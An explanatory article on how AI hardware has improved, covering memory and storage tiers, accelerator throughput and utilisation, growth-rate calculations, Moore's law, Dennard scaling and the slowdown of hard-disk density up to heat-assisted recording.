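# How AI hardware has improved, from hard disks to modern accelerators

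## What does it mean for AI hardware to improve?

AI hardware is the equipment used to train and run AI systems: processors, memory, storage, and the links that carry data between them. Computers have had all of these parts since the 1950s, and each now offers far more speed or capacity for the same money, though they have improved at very different rates. Different industries make them, and they have different physical limits.

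Most large AI systems today are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying it by billions of stored numbers called weights or parameters. Training finds good values for the weights by working through a huge body of text or images and adjusting them slightly at each step. Inference uses the finished weights to produce an answer. Both consist mainly of matrix multiplication and now run mostly on accelerators, chips built or adapted to do this arithmetic quickly. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

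A part of an AI computer can improve in capacity (how many bytes it holds), bandwidth (how many bytes it moves per second), latency (how long data takes to arrive after a request), arithmetic speed (how many operations it performs per second on numbers with a fractional part, measured in FLOP/s), price or energy use. A part can improve greatly on one measure and not at all on another, and which measure matters depends on where the part sits in the computer.

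### One training run

A training run begins with data on disk or flash. The Swiss language model Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, was trained on a dataset of about 63 terabytes of text, already split into the word fragments (tokens) that such models process. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training speed at first varied from run to run because unrelated jobs were competing for the same shared storage. The speed steadied after the team moved the dataset to flash. The team put the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the half-trained model, on hard disks because each checkpoint is one long sequential write, which disks handle well. According to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), small models finish each step quickly and so need many separate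 reads per second from storage, while large models need high storage bandwidth for their checkpoints.

The data goes from storage to DRAM, a server's working memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this stage in a cluster of 63 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. At the start of a run, storage delivered about 230 GB/s to the whole cluster, and over about 25 minutes each server copied about 200 GB into its roughly 2 terabytes of DRAM. Reads from storage then fell to almost nothing, because the servers had the data they needed in memory.

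Each accelerator also has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. It holds the weights and the intermediate results of the current step. Each GPU in Lablup's cluster has 192 GB of it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate figures for one unit of each kind of memory. The last column of the table is capacity divided by bandwidth, calculated from these figures.

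| One unit of | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Read latency | Power | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (card) | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of microseconds | 50 W | 17 minutes |
| DRAM (DDR5 module) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 12 W | 1.3 seconds |
| HBM (HBM4 stack) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 40 W | 0.03 seconds |

HBM has 32 times the bandwidth of the DRAM module and about the same latency. Flash has by far the most capacity but is the worst on every other measure except bytes held per watt.

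Modern GPUs do most of their AI work in tensor cores, arithmetic units that multiply small matrices in one step. In each processing block of NVIDIA's H100, the tensor cores can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the general-purpose cores can do 256 on 32-bit numbers (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). The chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of operations per cycle in each block multiplied by the number of blocks and the clock frequency.

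No single chip can train a large model in reasonable time, so the last stage is the interconnect, the links between chips. Each GPU works on its own share of the data, and the GPUs must combine the corrections they compute before the next step can begin. In Lablup's cluster, the links inside a server carry 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. The network between servers carries 400 GB/s per server, or 50 GB/s per GPU. Latency matters as well as bandwidth. Coles and colleagues found that, on up to 4,096 GPUs, communication limited Apertus more than peak arithmetic speed did. The software was making many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay, and merging them into fewer, larger ones helped.

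### One chatbot reply

A chatbot's weights are already in accelerator memory when a question arrives, so disks hardly affect how fast it answers. Ma and Patterson divide the work of answering into two phases. During prefill, the chips process all the question's tokens at once, and FLOP/s is often the limit. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and must fetch weights from memory again for each token. Decode does little arithmetic per byte fetched (low arithmetic intensity), so memory bandwidth is the limit.

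Suppose a model's weights fill one of the HBM4 stacks in the table above, and generating each token requires reading all of them. Reading the stack takes about 0.03 seconds, so memory bandwidth limits a single user's reply to about 34 tokens per second, whatever the chip's FLOP/s. Operators partly get around this by batching, which means using each read of the weights to serve many users.

Large models also span several chips, which exchange small messages very often during decode. For these messages, the delay of each one matters more than the link's bandwidth. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of decode speed, therefore describes hardware by its computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and the delay when chips synchronise.

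Energy use is harder to attribute to one component. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This includes energy used by the accelerators, the server's ordinary processor and DRAM, idle reserve machines, and the data centre's cooling and power conversion. A narrower count, closer to those in earlier studies, gives about 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The paper also reports that energy per prompt fell 33-fold over one year and attributes the fall to Google's software work, so energy per prompt is a poor guide to progress in chips.

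### Growth rates and doubling times

To compare parts as different as disks and GPUs, researchers usually fit the same curve to each:

Y = a·exp(bt)

An exponential trend has the form Y = ae^(bt), where Y is the quantity of interest, t is time in years, a is the starting value and b sets the pace. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Y = ln a + bt, and ordinary regression finds the line that best fits the data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 102 GPUs released up to 2025.

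In one year Y grows by a factor of exp(b), so the annual growth rate is exp(b) − 1. The doubling time T satisfies exp(bT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / b, or about 0.693 / b. A published annual growth rate r can be converted to a doubling time by substituting b = ln(1 + r) into this formula.

| Annual change | b | Doubling or halving time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +49% | ln 1.49 = 0.399 | doubles in 1.7 years | 54 |
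| +8.5% | ln 1.085 = 0.082 | doubles in 8.5 years | 2.3 |
| −13% | ln 0.87 = −0.139 | halves in 5.0 years | 0.25 |

The top row matches an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, for the computing performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. The middle row is close to the growth in the power rating of NVIDIA's top data-centre GPU. The bottom row is only for practice, but it helps prevent the common mistake of adding up yearly percentages. A price that falls 13% a year for five years falls by about half in total, not by 65%, because each year's cut applies to a smaller price.

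A fitted rate is also an average, so it can hide uneven progress between hardware generations. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year covers a period when performance per dollar grew about 6% a year, until mid-2024, and a later one when it roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which means a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. With only three years of data, the estimate depends a good deal on the start and end dates chosen.

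### Choices that change a measured trend

Careful measurements of the same trend can differ, partly because some track the best product and others the average one. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power rating of the fastest NVIDIA GPUs of each year grew 8.6% a year, doubling in about eight and a half years. Across all of the company's data-centre GPUs, it grew 4.6% a year and took 15 years to double. The rates differ because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts. Of the 102 GPUs, 60 have ratings between 200 and 300 watts, while the top models use special power supplies and exceed that limit. Someone planning a frontier training cluster needs the growth rate for the fastest GPUs. For the chips that companies in general own, the rate across all data-centre GPUs is closer, but an average weighted by sales is better still. Epoch AI uses such an average to get its 49% figure.

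A second choice is between peak speed and achieved speed. Data sheets give the peak, which depends on assumptions about the data and the clock frequency. NVIDIA's chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero, and the company often quotes the speed for such "sparse" data. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, which NVIDIA specifies at 360,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is 5,000 trillion per GPU, but the speed for ordinary dense data is half that. The peak also assumes the chip's highest clock frequency. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, note that power and temperature controls keep adjusting the clock, sometimes by hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

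Engineers express achieved speed as model FLOP utilisation. They count the operations that the model's mathematics requires (in training, about six per active parameter per token), divide by the time taken, and give the result as a percentage of the hardware's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a range of 20% to 70% for AI training. Recent figures are near the low end. Training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues cite as healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on B300 GPUs, or roughly 470 trillion FLOP/s out of a peak of 2,250 trillion, and 18% including the slow period after each restart. Self-reported utilisation can be very inaccurate. One job at NVIDIA reported 54% when hardware counters measured 26%, because the software had miscounted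 the model's operations.

Peak figures would still show the correct growth trend if utilisation stayed constant, but it may not. If a new chip has 2.5 times the peak performance of its predecessor but utilisation drops from 40% to 20%, the user gets only 25% more performance. Most long-run studies still use peak figures because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, every GPU has a specification, while no benchmark covers every GPU since 2007. Their growth rates, like most others in this field, therefore describe improvements in what chips could do under ideal conditions.

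Price is the least reliable of the three. Large buyers negotiate privately, and NVIDIA typically announces no retail price for its top data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because those GPUs had no usable release price. Release prices also don't reflect later changes in the market. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. However, its prices aren't fully comparable across companies. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. On that basis, one of Google's TPUs gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025. The gap would probably be smaller for an outside buyer.

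### Why the slowest part sets the speed

Suppose a job has two stages, loading data and computing, and each takes 50 minutes. Engineers then make computing 100 times faster and loading 3 times faster. Computing now takes half a minute and loading takes 16.7 minutes, so the whole job takes 17.2 minutes instead of 100, which is 5.8 times faster. Loading now takes up 97% of the time, so doubling the speed of computing again would save only 15 seconds, while doubling the speed of loading would save more than eight minutes. If loading stayed at its new speed, even an infinitely fast processor would make the job only 6 times faster than it was at the start.

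Computer architects call this reasoning Amdahl's law. The overall speedup depends on how the time was originally split. If computing had taken 95 of the original 100 minutes, the same two improvements would have made the job 38 times faster. The speedup also depends on whether the stages overlap, as they often do in training, where the next batch of data loads while the chips work on the current one. If the two stages originally took equal time, the same improvements would make the overlapped job exactly 3 times faster, matching the gain of the slower stage, and the processor would be idle 97% of the time.

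In real clusters, the slowest part can limit the whole system. When Lablup's runs restarted after a failure, loading took 33 minutes on average, yet the servers drew only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed. Requests spent more than half their time in queues, and Lablup concluded that doubling the speed of the storage network alone would probably do little for restart times. One slow server among many identical ones can also delay an entire run, because all the GPUs wait for each other at every step. Operators repeatedly kept the same few servers out of large jobs for this reason.

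The slowest part of a system can also change with the workload. Coles and colleagues had apparently fixed their storage problems with the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model when they turned to the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller model processed text faster, needed more data per second from fewer machines, and ran into the same storage problems again.

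## How fast did processors improve before AI chips?

Until about 2010, AI programs ran mostly on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer. Several researchers have estimated how much calculation a dollar bought over time, going back to the first electronic computers and in some cases to clerks with pencil and paper. For the decades after 1945, their estimates of long-run average growth in calculation per dollar range from about 35% to 57% a year, which means a doubling every one and a half to two and a half years.

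### Estimates of the cost of computing

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) plotted how many MIPS (millions of instructions per second) $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. That number grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. By his account, the doubling time then shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

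A mechanical calculator has no instructions to count, so Moravec needed a measure that would also fit early machines. He used an estimate of the information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

The score is an estimate of how much information each operation involves, divided by the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. Doubling a machine's speed doubles its score, but doubling its memory adds only 1 to the information estimate.

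William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, went further back in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which collects price and performance figures for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He measured old adding machines by their addition time. He measured computers from the 1940s to about 1975 with an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also accounts for memory, word length and the time for input and output. He measured recent machines by their scores on standard test programs. His costs include operating expenses and a yearly capital charge (10% interest plus 10% depreciation), spread over 2,000 hours of use.

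On this measure, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after the mid-1940s. Nordhaus puts the average improvement since 1945 at 45% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, the b in Y = a·exp(bt), so the ordinary annual growth rate is 57%. His estimates by decade, converted in the same way, vary a lot:

| Period | b | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
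|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 57% a year | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 53% a year | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 44% a year | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 24% a year | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 110% a year | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 84% a year | 1.1 years |

Joining several measures end to end over such a long period could have introduced large errors. Nordhaus checked this by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand according to Moravec's formula, and 410 billion times as powerful according to Nordhaus's index. The two figures are close, but the test covers only arithmetic.

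Nordhaus could not explain the slow years. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found a similar slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s in their roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute. They suggested that it came from cheap home computers, whose makers chose weaker processors to save money. If so, the slowdown partly reflects which computers people were buying, and the best available technology may have improved more steadily.

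Sandberg and Bostrom measured processor speed in two ways and adjusted all prices to 2007 dollars. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), or 51% a year. Performance per dollar on LINPACK, a program that measures FLOP/s by solving large systems of linear equations, grew tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2), or 35% a year. Neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, so the LINPACK figure is probably the better guide to what AI researchers gained, although its data are noisier.

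### How independent are the estimates?

The estimates share much of their data. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Nordhaus took much of the data for the first version of his study, from 2001, from Moravec. For the 2007 version he used McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a public table of processors. Sandberg and Bostrom also took most of their data from McCallum, so the agreement between Nordhaus's 57% and their 51% only weakly confirms either figure. Ray Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* also lists Moravec's data among its sources.

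For the early decades, Nordhaus also relied on Knight, who had rated each computer on about 30 characteristics and recorded how many seconds of its time a dollar would rent. Most users rented computers then. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) counts 225 machines in Knight's first dataset and 63 in his second. Comparing Moravec with McCallum gives better support for the overall trend, because AI Impacts found no sign that McCallum drew directly on Moravec's list. In both datasets, MIPS per dollar doubled in about two years or less after the war.

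There is no such agreement about the years before 1940. Moravec thought mechanical and electromechanical calculators had made calculation a thousand times faster than by hand. Nordhaus put the best pre-war machines at only 10 to 100 times the speed of hand calculation, and warned of large errors in his early data. In a 1909 test by the calculator maker Burroughs, its machine was six times as fast as a clerk adding by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds. The thousandfold figure therefore looks too high for ordinary office work.

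All these estimates also focus on calculation, though storage and input-output equipment made up most of the cost of some systems. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* cites an index by the economist Robert Gordon that adjusts mainframe prices for several features of the machine. By this index, what buyers got for their money improved by 23% a year from 1951 to 1983, about half of Nordhaus's rate for similar years. In a later example from Nordhaus, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 in 2005, or 27% of the $809 price of the Dell computer built around it.

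### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected doubling time to two years. Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months, which is a common version. People usually trace it to another Intel executive, David House, who was talking about chip performance.

The two-year version fits the early history of microprocessors well. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for Intel's Pentium 4 in November 2000. That is an 18,000-fold increase in 29 years, or a doubling every 2.05 years.

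Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and extra transistors do not automatically make a program run faster. Fast progress also began before the chip. Nordhaus estimates that computing per dollar grew by more than 50% a year between 1945 and 1965, when engineers built computers from vacuum tubes and then from separate transistors. Moore's law matters more for what came afterwards, because from the 1970s to the early 2000s each new generation of transistors was smaller and faster and used less power.

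### Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could have all these advantages together. A transistor is a switch, and switching it on and off means charging and discharging a small capacitance. The power this takes is approximately

P ≈ C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switching cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old size.

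The transistor now takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer, so it falls to 0.49/0.7 = 0.7 of its old value. The thinner layer needs less voltage to produce the same electric field, so the voltage V can also fall to 0.7 of its old value. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, which lets the clock run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.

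Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Since area per transistor has also fallen to 0.49, power per square millimetre hasn't changed. The chip has twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, and gives off no more heat than before. Voltage is essential to this result because it enters the formula squared:

| After shrinking to 0.7 | Voltage also falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage and clock fixed |
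|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

If the voltage stays fixed while the clock gets faster, heat per unit of area roughly doubles with each generation. After five generations it would be about 35 times as high, far more than a fan could remove. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat per unit of area rises by 43% per generation.

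Supply voltages fell from about 5 volts in the 1980s to just over 1 volt in the mid-2000s, then nearly stopped falling. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering the supply therefore means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor still leaks a little current when off, and at room temperature this leakage grows at least tenfold for every 0.06 to 0.1 volts taken off the threshold. By then, chips had hundreds of millions of transistors, and leakage had become a large part of their total power. Thinner insulating layers made it worse, because electrons can tunnel through a layer only a few atoms thick.

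*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Transistors kept getting smaller after that, so Moore's law continued.

### Clock speeds and multiple cores

As a result, growth in clock speeds slowed abruptly, from about tenfold in one decade to about 60% over the next two. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 8 MHz in the 1980s, 182 MHz in the 1990s and 1,800 MHz in 2000–2006. Intel sold a 3,800 MHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and cancelled a planned 4,000 MHz version the same year. Two decades later, its fastest desktop chip could briefly reach 6,200 MHz.

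Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Intel and AMD both began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. If a designer lowers a core's voltage and frequency by 20% each, its power falls to 0.8³ = 0.51 of the original, so two such cores use about as much power as the old single core. Together they do up to 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be split between them. A program that runs as one sequence of steps uses only one of the cores and is 20% slower than before. Lowering the voltage to add more cores also gets harder as the voltage approaches its lower limit.

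Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a whole chip finishes in a given time, from single-thread performance, the speed at which one core runs one sequence of instructions. In the sixth edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson estimate that single-processor performance grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, 12% a year from 2011 to 2015, and about 3.5% a year after that. Performance doubles in about 20 months at 52% a year, and in about 20 years at 3.5%. Before 2003, performance rose faster than transistor scaling alone would explain, because designers also used the extra transistors for larger on-chip memories and for circuits that run several instructions at once.

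Coyle and Hampton compared the two measures using the SPEC benchmarks, a set of realistic programs scored on both the time to complete a single task and the number of tasks completed in a given time (throughput). Single-task scores improved more slowly after 2005, while throughput scores kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015 and then slowed as well. The cost of computing also fell without slowing until the mid-2010s, though AI Impacts reported a severe slowdown in its own price figures for 2011–2017. Coyle and Hampton's sample consists largely of servers, which benefit more from extra cores than home computers do.

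Matrix multiplication divides easily into parts, so neural networks could use the extra cores. Later they could use GPUs, which have thousands of simpler arithmetic units.

### Computations per unit of energy

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combined Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of power use to calculate how many computations machines performed per kilowatt-hour. It found that this number had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946, or grown about 80-fold per decade. Koomey and Naffziger later found that the doubling time for machines at full load had lengthened to a little over two and a half years since about 2000, which gives about 14-fold growth per decade.

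The power formula accounts for roughly this much slowing. The energy for one switching operation is proportional to C·V², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. If both fall to 0.7 times their previous values with each generation, the energy falls to 0.34 times its previous value. With a new generation every two years, efficiency should then double every 1.3 years. If voltage stays the same, the energy falls only to 0.7 times its previous value, and efficiency doubles every 3.9 years. The measured rate lies between the two, as expected if voltage was still falling a little and designers were finding other savings, such as switching off idle parts of a chip. The calculation can't explain the earliest decades, when engineers were replacing vacuum tubes with transistors.

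### What neural-network researchers could run

Moravec argues that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even as computing became cheaper. That much power took a machine costing millions of dollars in the 1960s, a $100,000 Digital VAX in the early 1980s, a Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, and a $1,000 personal computer in 1990. Research groups had multiplied and funding had shrunk, so the field used falling prices to buy more computers of about the same speed. After 1990 the power per program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

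Moravec used this to explain why AI had made so little progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that the argument was incomplete and asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the median researcher's computer. Moravec himself names fields that always had access to the largest machines, including computer chess and oil exploration. Still, Moravec's prices and speeds are a useful record of what most AI laboratories had.

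LeNet, a family of neural networks for reading handwritten digits, is an example of what such hardware could train. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network with 9,760 adjustable parameters, trained on 7,291 images of digits from American mail. Going through the images 23 times took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. At six operations per connection per image, training required about 65 billion operations, so the workstation averaged roughly 250,000 useful operations per second.

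In 1998, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues described LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 parameters. They trained it for 20 passes over 60,000 images on a single 200 MHz processor in a Silicon Graphics server. By the same method of counting, this took about 38 times as much computation as the 1989 run, but still only two to three days. Computation in a run of similar length had therefore doubled about every 1.7 years, close to the long-run trend in MIPS per dollar, though the two computers did not cost the same.

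In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on the CPU of a MacBook Air laptop. Training took about 90 seconds, around 3,000 times faster than on the Sun workstation. Over 33 years, that means speed doubled every 2.9 years. This is slower than the trend of the 1990s, but a network this small leaves much of a modern processor idle.

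## Why did hard-disk progress slow down?

Hard disks reached a physical limit a few years after processor clocks did. A disk stores each bit in a small cluster of magnetic grains, and for about fifty years engineers raised capacity by shrinking both the clusters and the grains. By about 2010 they could not shrink the grains much further, because ordinary heat can flip the magnetization of a very small grain and erase the data. Harder magnetic materials resist this, but a conventional recording head cannot write on them. Growth in areal density, the number of bits per square inch, fell from about 40% a year to about 10%.

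### Five decades of shrinking

A hard disk contains one or more spinning platters with a magnetic coating. A head flies just above each surface, magnetises small areas in one direction or the other, and reads them back with a sensor. IBM's first disk, in 1956, stored 100 bits per inch of track and had 20 tracks per inch of radius, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), IBM researchers Thompson and Best explained why shrinking disk components had worked for so long. If designers halve every dimension of the head, the bits and the gap between them, and keep the same materials, the magnetic fields keep their shape and strength, so the disk works as before. Twice as many bits fit along each track and twice as many tracks fit on the platter, so density rises fourfold. Like Dennard scaling for transistors, this rule let designers increase density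 by shrinking every dimension in proportion.

Shrinking also required new parts. Early makers coated their platters with a paint of iron-oxide particles. Thin metal films gave a cleaner signal and a smoother surface, which let the head fly lower, but manufacturers feared that the films would wear and corrode. According to the Computer History Museum's *1982*, Francis King of Datapoint solved this with a hard carbon overcoat. SyQuest sold the first such disks in 1982, and the whole industry had switched by 1990.

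Smaller bits were also harder to read, because they produce a weaker signal in a coil. In 1990 IBM introduced a disk head with a magnetoresistive sensor, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg had discovered in 1988 that alternating magnetic and non-magnetic layers a few atoms thick produce a much larger change, called giant magnetoresistance. IBM used this effect in a disk drive in 1997. Bandić, Dobisz and colleagues, who worked at Hitachi, credit these heads with nearly a decade of growth approaching 100% a year. Thompson and Best also point to stronger competition and to smaller drives, which took less time to design.

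Until 2005, each bit's magnetisation lay flat along the track. Perpendicular recording stands it upright, which roughly doubles the field available for writing, according to the Computer History Museum's *2005*. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University had advocated the idea since the mid-1970s.

The table shows density through these changes. The figures up to 2015 come from the Computer History Museum's pages, mainly the one titled *2014*, and the last comes from *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026), a survey by two IBM engineers. The growth rates are calculated from the densities.

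| Year | Bits per square inch | Drive or technique | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2,000 | IBM's first disk | – |
| 1971 | 780,000 | IBM 3330 | 49% |
| 1990 | 107 million | First magnetoresistive disk head | 30% |
| 2005 | 133 billion | Early perpendicular recording | 61% |
| 2015 | 1 trillion | Mature perpendicular recording | 22% |
| 2025 | 2.13 trillion | Densest disk on sale | 8% |

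Scientific American's 2005 profile *Kryder's Law* named the fast growth after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Density had risen from 2,000 bits to 100 gigabits per square inch in 49 years, a factor of 50 million. That gives b = ln(50,000,000)/49 = 0.362, or 44% a year, with a doubling every 1.9 years. Density then rose to about 2,130 gigabits per square inch by 2025, which gives b = ln(21.3)/20 = 0.153, or 17% a year, with a doubling every 4.5 years. Kryder's law had failed by about 2010, though his 2009 forecast for 2020 still assumed growth of about 40% a year.

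### Why small grains lose their data

Each grain behaves like a bar magnet that can point either way along one axis. To turn round, it must cross an energy barrier of about KᵤV, where V is the grain's volume and Kᵤ measures how strongly the material resists turning. Heat gives the grain random kicks with a typical energy of k_BT, which is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. The average wait before a kick takes the grain over the barrier is

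τ = τ₀·exp(KᵤV / k_BT)

where τ₀ is the time between attempts. Taking τ₀ as one nanosecond, a common assumption, gives these waits:

| KᵤV / k_BT | Average time before a grain flips |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 50 | 160,000 years |
| 40 | 7.5 years |
| 35 | 18 days |
| 30 | 3 hours |

Weller and Doerner (1999) found the first signs of decay in experiments at a ratio of about 35. They estimated that storing data for ten years at the densities then in prospect would require a ratio of about 60. A ratio of 40 is too low because grains vary in size and the smallest flip first, and because magnetic fields from neighbouring bits lower the barrier.

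Halving every dimension of a grain cuts its volume, and therefore the ratio, to an eighth. A ratio of 60 falls to 7.5, and the grain flips within about two microseconds. Even a 10% cut in diameter, at the same thickness, lowers the ratio from 60 to 49 and makes the grain flip about 90,000 times sooner on average.

One way around this was to put fewer grains in each bit. Thompson and Best describe a few hundred grains per bit in 2000, while IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves* gives about ten in 2019. But the edge of a bit follows the edges of its grains, so a bit with few grains has a ragged border and gives a noisy signal. Better error correction can make up for only part of the noise.

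Another way to keep small grains stable was to use a material with a higher Kᵤ. IEEE Spectrum reports that the smallest grains shrank from 9.5 to 7 nanometres across in five years. If their thickness stayed the same, they lost 46% of their volume, so Kᵤ had to rise about 1.8-fold to keep them equally stable. But the head needs a stronger field to write to a material with a higher Kᵤ, and the magnetic materials available for the head limit that field. Designers therefore could not make grains that were small, stable and writable all at once.

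Perpendicular recording relieved this conflict for about a decade. Its density reached 1 terabit per square inch in 2015 and was close to its limit at about 1.2 terabits in 2023, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023*. Density therefore grew only about 2% a year. Drive capacity still doubled, from 10 TB in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021, as Tom's Hardware reported. Much of the increase came from extra platters, which makers could fit by filling the drive with helium instead of air. The top models went from seven platters to nine, then ten. Chipmakers had similarly added cores when clock speeds stalled. But every extra platter needs its own coating and heads, so adding platters lowers the cost per terabyte less than raising density does.

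### Writing with heat

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses grains of an iron-platinum alloy that an ordinary head could not magnetise at room temperature. A laser in the head heats one tiny area to about 450 °C, where the alloy loses most of its resistance to being magnetised, and the head sets the area's magnetic direction with a normal magnetic field. The area cools within about a nanosecond and the grains become stable again.

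The heated area must be much narrower than the wavelength of the laser light, so a lens cannot focus the beam tightly enough. Seagate's engineers instead shine the light on what they call the lollipop, a metal disc 200 nanometres across with a short peg on one side. The light makes electrons in the metal oscillate, and the peg passes their energy into a narrow area of the platter.

Early versions had a gold peg that melted after a few minutes. When Seagate's chief executive showed a HAMR drive to Wall Street analysts in 2012, the company sent ten drives and an engineer to swap them if they failed. The drives lasted perhaps 10 hours on average, and some lasted 10 minutes. Seagate later thickened the lollipop, changed its material and redesigned the head to carry heat away. By 2019, Seagate said a head could write petabytes (thousands of terabytes) without failing.

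HAMR also required new glass platters, a new magnetic layer and new heads all at once, and large customers then had to test the finished drives. Meanwhile, adding platters was a safer way to increase capacity. Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, promised in 2017 to use microwaves instead of heat and expected 40 TB drives by 2025, but it has since turned to HAMR as well. In *The HAMR Future*, Western Digital expects its existing method to reach 60 TB and HAMR to reach 100 TB or more.

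RCA engineers filed a patent on the principle behind heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) in 1954. Seagate demonstrated HAMR in 2002 and predicted in 2008 that it would start replacing perpendicular recording in 2009, according to *Storage Roundup* (2025) on DSHR's Blog. Large-scale shipments began only in early 2025, about 16 years after the predicted date.

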